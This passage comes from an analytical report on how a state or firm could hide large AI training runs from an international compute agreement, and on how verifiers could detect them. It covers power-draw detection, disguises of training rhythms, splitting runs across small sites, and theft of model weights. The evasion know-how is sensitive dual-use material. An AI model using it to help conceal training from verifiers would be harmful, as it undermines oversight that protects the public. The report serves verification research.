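| France | 50% | 2.2% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 3.9% |

Only a few countries with very large grids could hide a load of about a gigawatt in their national electricity totals. A statistician would notice an unexplained 4% of British electricity, but could easily miss 0.1% of China's. Even the countries with the largest grids would struggle to hide the largest sites now planned. OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If it drew that much continuously, it would use the equivalent of about a sixth of France's average output, or almost 1% of China's.

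National totals also understate how hard the run is to hide, because all the electricity has to reach one place. A gigawatt site usually needs high-voltage transmission lines, and building them involves many people. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* explains that a US developer needs an agreement for every property the line crosses, as well as state and local approval. Holdouts among 1,700 landowners have stalled one line between Kansas and Indiana for more than a decade. An authoritarian government could override the landowners, but they would still see the towers.

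### Does on-site generation remove the problem?

On-site generation keeps a site's load out of the utility's records, and developers are already turning to it to avoid waiting for the grid. SpaceXAI is building a 1.2 GW power station, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) cites the group's October count of 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. It estimates that about a quarter of the power at Anthropic's identified sites will come from on-site gas.

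The power station is itself conspicuous. xAI had been seeking permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but a photograph taken on 31 March 2025, during a flight for the legal advocacy group Southern Environmental Law Center, showed 35. Thermal images that the group published later that spring showed heat coming from 33 of them, which meant that nearly all were running. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI began removing turbines after public complaints and received approval for 15 permanent ones in July. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

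Analysts also estimated the site's grid supply from overhead images. The local utility had labelled one substation in an image as having a planned capacity of 150 MW. A third substation on the site was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it had a similar capacity, and the utility's announcement supported this.

Counting turbines on site can be more reliable than counting orders. For Abilene, the data company Cleanview lists up to 29 turbines of one type and several of another, totaling about 1,180 MW. Epoch's image from September 2025 showed ten turbines, including unfinished ones, which would supply about 350 MW at roughly 35 MW each. Some of the turbines on order may have been meant for later phases or other sites.

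On-site generation also releases more heat. The Better Data Center Project estimates that 80% of Anthropic's on-site capacity will be simple turbines and engines, which are less efficient than the best gas plants. If such a plant turns 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity, it needs 3.4 GW of fuel to supply 1.3 GW. All of that energy ends up as heat at the site, compared with 1.3 GW if the electricity comes from the grid. The plant would burn nearly eight million cubic metres of gas a day, so it would need a large pipeline, and the gas supplier would have records of the deliveries.

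A gas plant next to a data centre will attract less suspicion as the arrangement becomes common. If developers built all 177 GW, it could power more than 130 sites of 1.3 GW each. But this mostly helps a site that already looks like a data centre, and a verifier could ask the owner of each such site to declare it. A covert site could instead pass as an ordinary power station. But ordinary power stations send their electricity away over transmission lines, so one that burned gas all year and exported little would look odd.

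Few other disguises are available at this size. A smelter that draws 1.3 GW makes about 800,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, and few of the world's smelters are that large. If one stopped producing, the world's aluminium supply would fall by about 1%. An underground site would need about 31 cubic metres of cooling water per second, the flow of a medium-sized river, if the water warmed by 10 °C.

Even a powerful state probably has less than a 1% chance of keeping a gigawatt site unnoticed from the start of construction to the end of a training run. A state that refused inspections might have a 10% chance of keeping other countries unsure of the site's purpose until the run was over. These figures are judgments, but the evidence for them is better than for smaller sites because outsiders have tracked several real gigawatt sites.

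### An undeclared run inside a visible site

An operator who can't hide the site could still declare it and hide a training run inside. Satellite images do little to reveal such a run because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, a finished data centre changes very little on the outside.

The site's power draw may reveal more, because the chips in a training run work in step. They compute together at high power, then draw about 30% less while they exchange results, and repeat this roughly once a second. Inference lacks this regular cycle because user requests arrive at irregular times. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that training the largest Llama 3.1 model caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts in the data centre's power draw.

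Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that looks for the rhythm in readings from one power meter. The rhythm drifts over time because every step waits for the slowest chip, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out. It then looks for the path through the frames that has the highest score:

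score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) / number of frames

A slowly drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it without the large jumps in frequency that make random fluctuations score badly. The program reports training when the score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of traces without a large training run would reach.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at every tested level of drift in the rhythm. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

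A simple meter will do, but it must take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Utilities' billing meters usually record only once every fifteen minutes to an hour, so a verifier could not apply the method to existing billing records.

With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that combines the evidence over a whole day. It raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

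They then tested the program against operators who disguise their training. Most disguises had little effect. The strongest one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would probably never have flagged them, however long it ran.

Disguise also made training less efficient. In small tests, the two most effective disguises required 93% and 267% more compute to reach the same result. The 93% figure matters more because it belongs to the disguise that was hardest to detect. Better tuning reduced it to 81%. The model in these tests had only 30 million parameters, so the penalty could be quite different for a frontier model.

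If the penalty were 93%, a disguised run that used a whole gigawatt site for 100 days would achieve as much as an ordinary run of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than twice Grok 4's training compute. A penalty of this size would slow an evader but wouldn't stop a site this large from training a very capable model.

All the detection figures come from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements of real hardware, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the method will raise more false alarms. They also mention a disguise they did not simulate, which would cost the operator money but would not slow training. They think a verifier could counter it by placing meters closer to the chips.

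The simulations suggest that attempts to disguise the power swings mostly fail against a good detector if they reduce performance only slightly. Scher and Thiergart had expected that such disguises would probably work. The question will remain unsettled until someone tests the method on a real cluster.

The size of the hidden run also matters. The program detected every simulated run that took at least a fifth of the site's AI power, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test smaller shares. A current frontier run of 200 MW would be a fifth of a gigawatt site, just within the tested range. A 10 MW run would be 1% of the site and might well escape notice. The site may also have permission to do some training, which produces the same kind of rhythm, and the program can't distinguish the runs or measure the size of each.

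### How much could the total energy hide?

A verifier might hope to settle the size of a run by comparing the site's total energy use with the work its operator has declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that this is a weak check. The energy that a chip uses per operation depends on how it does the work, and a meter can't see that. If declared work could plausibly have used more energy than it did, the difference could pay for hidden work:

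most hidden operations = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Researchers calculated from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips that a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use numbers with fewer bits, which the chip processes faster. This is an upper limit, and real schedules may all fall short of it, but the researchers constructed one that hid 41%.

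The strictest additional checks, which include rerunning the declared work, lower the limit to 5.9%. At a gigawatt site, that is still a lot of computation. In 100 days at full rated speed, 770,000 H100s could perform about 6.7 × 10^27 operations, and 5.9% of that is 3.9 × 10^26, close to the size of the Grok 4 run. The pattern of the power draw is therefore a better sign of hidden training than the total, although the total can help to set an upper bound on the size of a run.

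### Measuring individual chips

Meters on individual chips give a much clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

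They also tried four disguises. The program detected at least 99% of training under three of them, even without examples of that disguise. Under the fourth it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Unlike the simulations of a whole site, these results come from real hardware, but from only one chip.

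*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learned from recordings of the declared work on one H200 and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An operator who corrupted the recordings could make the program miss training without any sign that something was wrong, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

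Neither method is ready for a large site. If all eight buildings at Abilene hold about 50,000 chips, as Epoch estimates for the first, the site has some 400,000. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, monitoring all of them would produce about 45,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could instead monitor a random sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one chip from the hidden run is

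1 − (1 − share of chips in the run)^(number of chips in the sample)

If a run uses a fifth of the chips, a sample of 14 has a 96% chance of including at least one chip from the run. For a run on 1% of the chips, the verifier needs to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. This works only if the operator can't predict which chips the verifier will choose, or move the forbidden work elsewhere once the probes are in place.

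All these meters require access to the site and protection from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor probes on individual chips continuously, on site. A meter on the site's main supply would be less intrusive, but the host must still let the verifier install it. With a gigawatt site, the verifier at least knows where to request access, and other countries can see if the host refuses.

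A state that refused all meters and inspections at a declared gigawatt site would have perhaps an 80% chance of finishing an undeclared 200 MW run there before anyone could prove it. Its main risk of exposure would be informants. If the verifier controlled a fast meter and could inspect the site after an alarm, the chance might fall to about 20%, provided the simulation results hold for real data centres.

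## Does splitting a run across many small sites keep it hidden?

Fifteen to twenty sites of 10 MW each would draw as much power as a current frontier run, and a hundred would draw a gigawatt. Someone who can hide one such site might build many and train a single model across all of them. The sites would have to work together over long distances, and nearly all of them would have to stay hidden at the same time.

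### Why the chips have to exchange data

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, or internal numbers. The simplest way to divide this work between sites is data parallelism, in which every site keeps its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then average their adjustments to keep the copies identical, so at every step they must send an amount of data comparable in size to the model.

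Home internet connections are far too slow for a large training run split across many small sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange between sites would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

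Dedicated cables can link distant sites without slowing training much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

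That plan gets around a shortage of power but doesn't help hide the run, since even the smallest of the 23 sites draws 300 MW. Dedicated fibre would be affordable for small sites too. At Epoch's prices, linking twenty of them along a 1,000 km route would cost about $60 million, or roughly 1% of the price of their chips. But digging the route would need permits and crews, and anyone who found one site could follow the cable to the next.

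### Training with less communication

Low-communication methods let the sites use ordinary connections. In the best known, DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. The sites then calculate

shared update = average over all sites of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

and each continues from the updated model. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and the original experiments found only a small loss in performance. Later methods also compress what the sites send.

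Several groups have used such methods to train models over the internet. The compute figures for the two larger models below come from a standard approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
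| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* described Consilience as the largest distributed run up to then, but the model's MMLU score is no better than guessing. Covenant-72B is much better evidence that the approach works. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the normal way on nearly twice as much data. That is still a modest result by 2026 standards. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

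Up to twenty participants contributed to Covenant-72B at a time, most of them with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds Lidin and colleagues give. Each participant had to send about 2 gigabytes and download as much from each of the others, which would take around ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The real connections were probably faster, and a well-funded covert operator would have faster connections too.

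The bigger uncertainty is whether these methods work at larger scale. Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, which draw roughly 0.3 MW. A single 10 MW site could do more than fifty times as much training in 100 days, and Grok 4 used a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Nobody has publicly shown these methods working between 10 MW sites. Epoch AI still expects much larger runs to be technically feasible, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to save bandwidth. It doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, but a state could buy them.

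The newest methods also cope with the loss of a site. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that never wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates arrive, and a group that drops out can rejoin later. In a simulation of the failures expected from 1.2 million chips, eight groups kept 88% of the computing capacity productive, compared with 58% for a conventional run. The groups can use different generations of chip, and new groups can join partway through. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters, but the design would let a run continue after police raided one of its sites.

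Some parts of training are even easier to divide. Developers now often improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Sites can generate these attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training the model on them.

### How much efficiency is lost

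Spreading a run over more sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so the run needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If the same factor applied to every further eightfold increase, the penalty would be

compute needed = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

This gives about 1.8 times for twenty sites, 2.5 times for a hundred and 6 times for ten thousand. Epoch calls its extrapolation naive, and it may be too pessimistic. Douillard and colleagues found that models trained in eight groups performed about as well as conventionally trained ones at all three sizes they compared, and that the method did relatively better as models grew.

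With the full penalty, matching a single-site 200 MW run would take about forty 10 MW sites, or twenty such sites training for about 180 days instead of 100.

### The chance that every site stays hidden

If each site has the same independent chance of discovery in a year, then

chance that all stay hidden = (1 − yearly chance per site)^(sites × years)

The table covers one year. The compute column assumes 100 days of training on H100s and includes Epoch's penalty. The 20% column matches the earlier estimate for a state hiding a single site, and the other two rates are invented.

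| 10 MW sites | Effective FLOP | 1% per site | 10% per site | 20% per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 82% | 12% | 1% |
| 40 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 67% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 37% | 0.003% | Almost zero |

If each site has a 10% chance of being found within a year, the chance that a hundred sites all stay hidden for the year is about 0.003%, and investigators would find the first after about five weeks on average. Even if the risk of discovery began only when training did, the chance that all hundred would stay hidden for 100 days would be under 6%.

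Smaller sites would each be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. But the operator would need more of them, and all would have to stay hidden. For a 50% chance of that over a year, each of twenty sites can have at most a 3.4% chance of discovery, while each of two hundred 1 MW sites can have at most 0.35%. Splitting each site into ten therefore helps only if the smaller sites are each about ten times less likely to be found. It also raises the efficiency penalty to 2.8.

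### Are the sites really independent?

The sites would have the same owner and probably the same cover story, so their risks of discovery would be correlated. This can make it much more likely that they all stay hidden than the formula implies. Suppose the cover is equally likely to be good or poor, and each site's yearly risk of discovery is 1% if it is good and 19% if it is poor. The average risk is still 10%, but the chance that twenty sites all stay hidden for a year rises from 12% to 42%. For a hundred sites it rises from 0.003% to 18%, nearly all of it from the case where the cover is good. A state that controls its own electricity records and keeps inspectors out of every site is roughly in that case.

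The same links make a first discovery much worse for the operator, because they can lead investigators to the other sites. Investigators could ask the cooling-equipment supplier where else it had delivered the same order, look up where the technicians had worked before, or search satellite images for buildings of the same design. A supplier or engineer who deals with all twenty sites may also notice a pattern that nobody at a single site would see, a risk that the formula leaves out.

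Investigators who search one site could also learn that it is part of a larger run. With data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model, and the model's size would suggest that the run is too large for one site. Records of updates from other sites would confirm this. The run could continue at the remaining sites, but other governments would know that someone was breaking the agreement.

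An internet provider would have little reason to question the network traffic. If twenty sites trained a model with a trillion parameters and compressed their updates as Covenant-72B did, each would send about 27 gigabytes every 20 minutes and receive about 520, an average of 3.5 gigabits per second. Some 700 people streaming high-definition video would use as much. But once investigators had found one site, its provider's records could show which addresses it exchanged data with. The operator could disguise those addresses, as Chinese Bitcoin miners apparently did, but every site would still have to reach the others somehow. In Covenant-72B, all the updates passed through one company's cloud storage, and Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants from a public record.

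Power readings might link the sites too. If all of them stopped computing for a minute every 20 minutes to exchange data, a grid operator with fast meters might notice their power draw dropping at the same time. Nobody appears to have tested this, and training methods that exchange data in the background wouldn't cause such a pause.

### What this means for verification

Rules on AI compute are easier to enforce when the chips are in a few large buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two developments that weaken this advantage: large companies training across several distant clusters, and communities training over the internet. A covert split run would have a single owner, like the company runs, but use small sites, like the community runs.

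*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts thousands of high-end chips as one large cluster if a single entity controls them, even if they are spread over many locations. One of its four subgoals for verification is to check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large decentralised collection of chips. A 10 MW site with 7,700 H100s would count as a large cluster on its own, so the definition matters most for sites with a few hundred chips each.

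The definition closes the gap in the rules, but a verifier still has to find the chips. The framework also covers small violations that add up, such as a run that uses some hidden chips and some unreported time at a declared site. Its suggested remedy is a safety margin, such as checking each category down to half the overall limit. That works for a violation split in two, but for one split into forty equal parts, the verifier would have to check down to a fortieth of the limit, which would mean checking many ordinary businesses. A register of chips avoids this problem because the number of missing chips is the same however many buildings they are in.

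### How large a run could splitting hide?

Splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Twenty sites would hold 154,000 H100s, worth about $4.8 billion. Forty would hold 308,000, worth $9.6 billion and equal to almost a third of the roughly one million untraced AI chips. A hundred would hold 770,000, more than three quarters of the untraced chips.

Splitting a run may not reduce the number of people involved either. If each site needs thirty staff and a central team of fifty runs the training, twenty sites employ 650 people and forty employ 1,250. If each person has the invented 0.2% chance per year of exposing the project, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 73% for twenty sites and 92% for forty. At a tenth of that rate, it is 12% and 22%. Builders and suppliers would add to these numbers.

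A state with enough chips could plausibly hide ten to twenty sites, or 100 to 200 MW in total. Running H100s, these sites could perform 1.7 to 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a third to a little over half of Grok 4's training compute. Newer chips would raise that by half or more. The chance of keeping all twenty sites hidden for a year is perhaps 25%, well above the 1% from the formula, because a state's sites would tend to stay hidden or be found together. This is lower than the 40% estimated for a state that runs a single 200 MW site and refuses inspections, but the two figures measure different things. Other countries would probably notice the single site and remain unsure of its purpose, while the twenty small ones might escape notice. Splitting would look more attractive if inspectors could visit any suspicious site at short notice, because they would first have to find the sites.

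Even a state would have at most a few per cent chance of keeping all of a hundred sites hidden. A private firm would have difficulty hiding even ten from its own government, which could trace the rest after finding one.

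## Is evasion realistic only below the frontier?

A private firm might hide a 10 MW training run from its own government, and a state might hide a 100 to 200 MW run from other states, according to the estimates so far. The largest runs of late 2026 draw about 150 to 200 MW. If every run small enough to hide is too small to produce a frontier model, a verifier who can find only large sites can still detect the training of the most capable models.

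That condition clearly holds today for a 10 MW site. It barely holds for a state willing to risk a 200 MW site, though it should hold better as frontier runs grow. How much the condition helps depends on whether the danger comes from the best model in the world or from any model above a certain level.

### The gap today

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run would have reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hardware suggests a lower figure. If its 100,000 chips are as fast as those at Abilene, they equal about 250,000 H100s, which would perform almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. OpenAI used "more than" 100,000 chips and may have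 trained for longer, so Astra's training compute probably lies between the two figures.

The table compares 100-day runs with earlier models of similar size. The newer chips are as efficient as Abilene's.

| IT power | Chips | FLOP in 100 days | Models of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | H100 | 2.6 × 10^25 | GPT-4, Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25) |
| 10 MW | Newer | 4.3 × 10^25 | Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0 × 10^25) |
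| 100 MW | H100 | 2.6 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) |
| 100 MW | Newer | 4.3 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |

The figures for individual models are estimates by Epoch AI, which labels those for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 speculative. Its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet relies on Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The true value could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

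So a hidden 10 MW run with newer chips is 20 to 70 times smaller than a frontier run. At fivefold growth a year, developers close that gap in roughly two to two and a half years. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A 10 MW site of H100s would need nearly three months for one such run.

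An evader could narrow the gap by training longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A 10 MW site that ran for a year would cut the gap to a factor of 5 to 20, if it stayed hidden that long.

At 100 MW the gap is only a factor of two to seven, and 200 MW of newer chips would equal Astra by the lower estimate. A state that refuses inspections has perhaps a 40% chance of finishing such a run, so some evaders could still reach the frontier. But Epoch AI expects the power draw of the largest runs to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, a frontier run would draw 330 to 440 MW by late 2027, and a 200 MW site would fall behind too.

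### How quickly a small site improves

A fixed amount of electricity can power more training every year as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart give a gain in performance per watt of 1.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's newer figure is roughly 1.4-fold for leading AI chips. The gain is 1.26-fold across a broader set of chips used in machine learning.

Better algorithms add to this, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The time a site takes to become ten times as effective is

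years = 1 / log₁₀(yearly gain)

| What improves | Yearly gain | Years to gain tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, broader set | 1.26 | 10 |
| Chips, Epoch AI's leading set | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Chips, Scher and Thiergart's figure | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Algorithms only | 3 | 2.1 |
| Algorithms and chips at 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Algorithms and chips at 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

The threefold gain is illustrative. Progress could slow if an agreement restricted research, or speed up as AI systems take over the work.

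A register that tracked every new chip would leave a covert site with its original hardware. But the table shows that if algorithms kept improving at that pace, this would only delay a tenfold gain from about 1.5 years to 2.1.

Real data centres show the hardware trend. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site with three operating buildings and two more expected, each with 79 MW of IT power. The table compares individual Omaha buildings with Epoch AI's current figures for four of the largest sites.

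| Site or building | Date | H100-equivalents per MW | FLOP from 10 MW in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, building 1 | April 2024 | 510 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| New Carlisle | Late 2026 | 790 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Colossus 2 | Late 2026 | 1,180 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Late 2026 | 1,210 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Abilene | Late 2026 | 1,240 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Google Omaha, building 3 | June 2026 | 1,400 | 4.9 × 10^25 |
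| Google Omaha, building 5 | July 2028, projected | 5,080 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

Building 5 is projected to have ten times the computing capacity of building 1 on the same power, a little over four years later. That is a gain of 1.7-fold a year, slightly faster than Scher and Thiergart's figure. Google had not started construction as of May 2026, and Epoch infers the planned building from cleared land. The gain for Omaha as a whole is smaller, at 4.5-fold, or 1.4-fold a year, because the total includes the older buildings and their older chips.

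If the projection is right, 10 MW of the chips in building 5 could take 100 days to complete a training run larger than Claude Opus 4's. Today's sites differ so much in computing capacity per megawatt that an analyst who knows only a site's power could misjudge its capacity by a factor of 1.5 or more.

### A moving frontier and a fixed danger

A 10 MW site improves over time but falls further behind the frontier. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, which is 400 to 1,600 times the power of such a site, compared with 15 to 20 times now.

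Scher and Thiergart discuss a "performance effect" that explains why the leaders tend to stay ahead. Whoever has the most compute can also use each efficiency gain to build a still better model. A government can therefore concentrate on large sites if it mainly fears a rival overtaking it, or if it expects to use the best models to defend against weaker ones.

Other dangers don't depend on who is ahead. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere may be little protection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for dangerous capabilities to fall as algorithms improve, which would put those capabilities within reach of more people. With the yearly gains above, a capability that needs a 200 MW run today would need a 10 MW run in about two years, or in a little under three years without newer chips.

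The comparison also assumes that the frontier keeps moving. An agreement that capped training would stop it, at least among developers who complied, and their lead would provide less protection the more effectively the agreement held them back. If an evader still had access to better algorithms, a hidden 10 MW run could then catch up with the last lawful frontier models within two or three years and later pass them.

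### Shortcuts for an evader

An evader may not have to train a model from scratch. The most direct shortcut is to steal a finished model's parameters, or weights. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping the weights of powerful models in a few closely guarded places, but say that security that can stop the most capable states could take many years to develop.

A thief could then improve the model with post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from successful attempts at problems. A ten-megawatt site with 7,700 H100s could generate about a billion attempts in 100 days. This assumes that the stolen model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, and that each attempt takes 33,000 tokens. At about two operations per parameter, each token would take 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Chips reach low utilisation when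 they generate text, but even at 10% the site would produce nearly four million tokens a second, or 33 trillion in 100 days.

Theft could therefore remove most of the gap at once, and finding every large data centre would not prevent it. Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, is less of a threat because it needs continued access to the stronger model, which the owner can restrict. The new model also usually remains somewhat worse.

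Reinforcement learning suits small sites because they can generate attempts separately. But a method that works well at 10 MW may work better at 200 MW, and Epoch AI expects reinforcement learning to give the largest developers a reason to keep increasing their compute too.

### What else a frontier developer needs

Final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute at three developers. If an evader needed experiments in the same proportion, a 10 MW site would take 400 days to complete the experiments and one 100-day final run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says developers do so many experiments to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run.

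Grok 4 may show how weaker methods limit what a developer gets from a large training run. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Transformer reports that some people suspect it lacked other developers' algorithmic improvements. A secret team with poor methods would waste much of its limited compute, but one that had recruited from a leading developer might skip most of the experiments and get more from a small run.

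Leading developers also spend far more than a small covert project could. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends enough to buy the H100s for a 10 MW site about every two days.

Running a model also takes power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A 10 MW site would have less than 1% of that, too little to serve hundreds of millions of people. But the four million tokens a second from the earlier example would be enough for about 77,000 copies of the stolen model running at once, at 50 tokens a second each. Those copies could do a great deal of secret research or hacking, so the power needed for large-scale use is a weak safeguard against an evader who has no customers.

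### How uranium enrichment became easy to hide

Foreign analysts could measure a country's uranium enrichment from its power supply until a new technology eliminated most of the need for electricity. The isotope U-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, but a weapon normally needs about 90%. The first large plants used gaseous diffusion. Pumps forced a uranium gas through porous barriers many times, and the slightly lighter U-235 molecules passed through a little more easily. The American plant at Oak Ridge drew about 2,000 MW, according to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*.

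Henry Lowenhaupt worked on Soviet nuclear sites for the CIA. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply, showed him a photograph of the control board for the Urals power grid from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. Tape covered the names and meters. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Reeves worked out what was on the board.

Reeves first recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm from the arrangement of its power lines, then worked outwards from there. He drew on 103 references in Soviet newspapers and technical journals and on reports from former prisoners of war. Photographs from unmanned balloons showed strips cut through the forest, and from their width he could judge how many lines ran along them. In April 1959 he estimated that the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. Photographs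 taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

The plant was hard to conceal within the Urals because it needed about 15% of the region's available generating capacity, which a CIA report put at 6,500 MW.

Even then, electricity was more useful for measuring a plant than for finding one. Analysts already knew about Verkh-Neyvinsk. They located another plant, near Tomsk, largely through a German prisoner who had worked nearby as a tailor and seen 12,000 convicts working in a fenced area. A fur hat from a former Tomsk resident carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. A U-2 confirmed the location in August 1957.

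Power readings also left the plants' output uncertain. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by 1965 the United States had identified every Soviet centre producing bomb material and knew with reasonable accuracy how much power the diffusion plants used, but not how efficiently they used it. An analyst who knows a data centre's power draw but not what chips it has would be similarly unsure of its computing output.

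Meanwhile, Soviet engineers were moving to gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. One separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment, takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity with diffusion and about 50 with modern centrifuges, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

The Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the same complex whose power Reeves measured two years later. Its next centrifuge plant was inside one of the old diffusion buildings, according to *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004). A much larger one was fully operating by 1964. In July of that year, a US intelligence estimate wrongly judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

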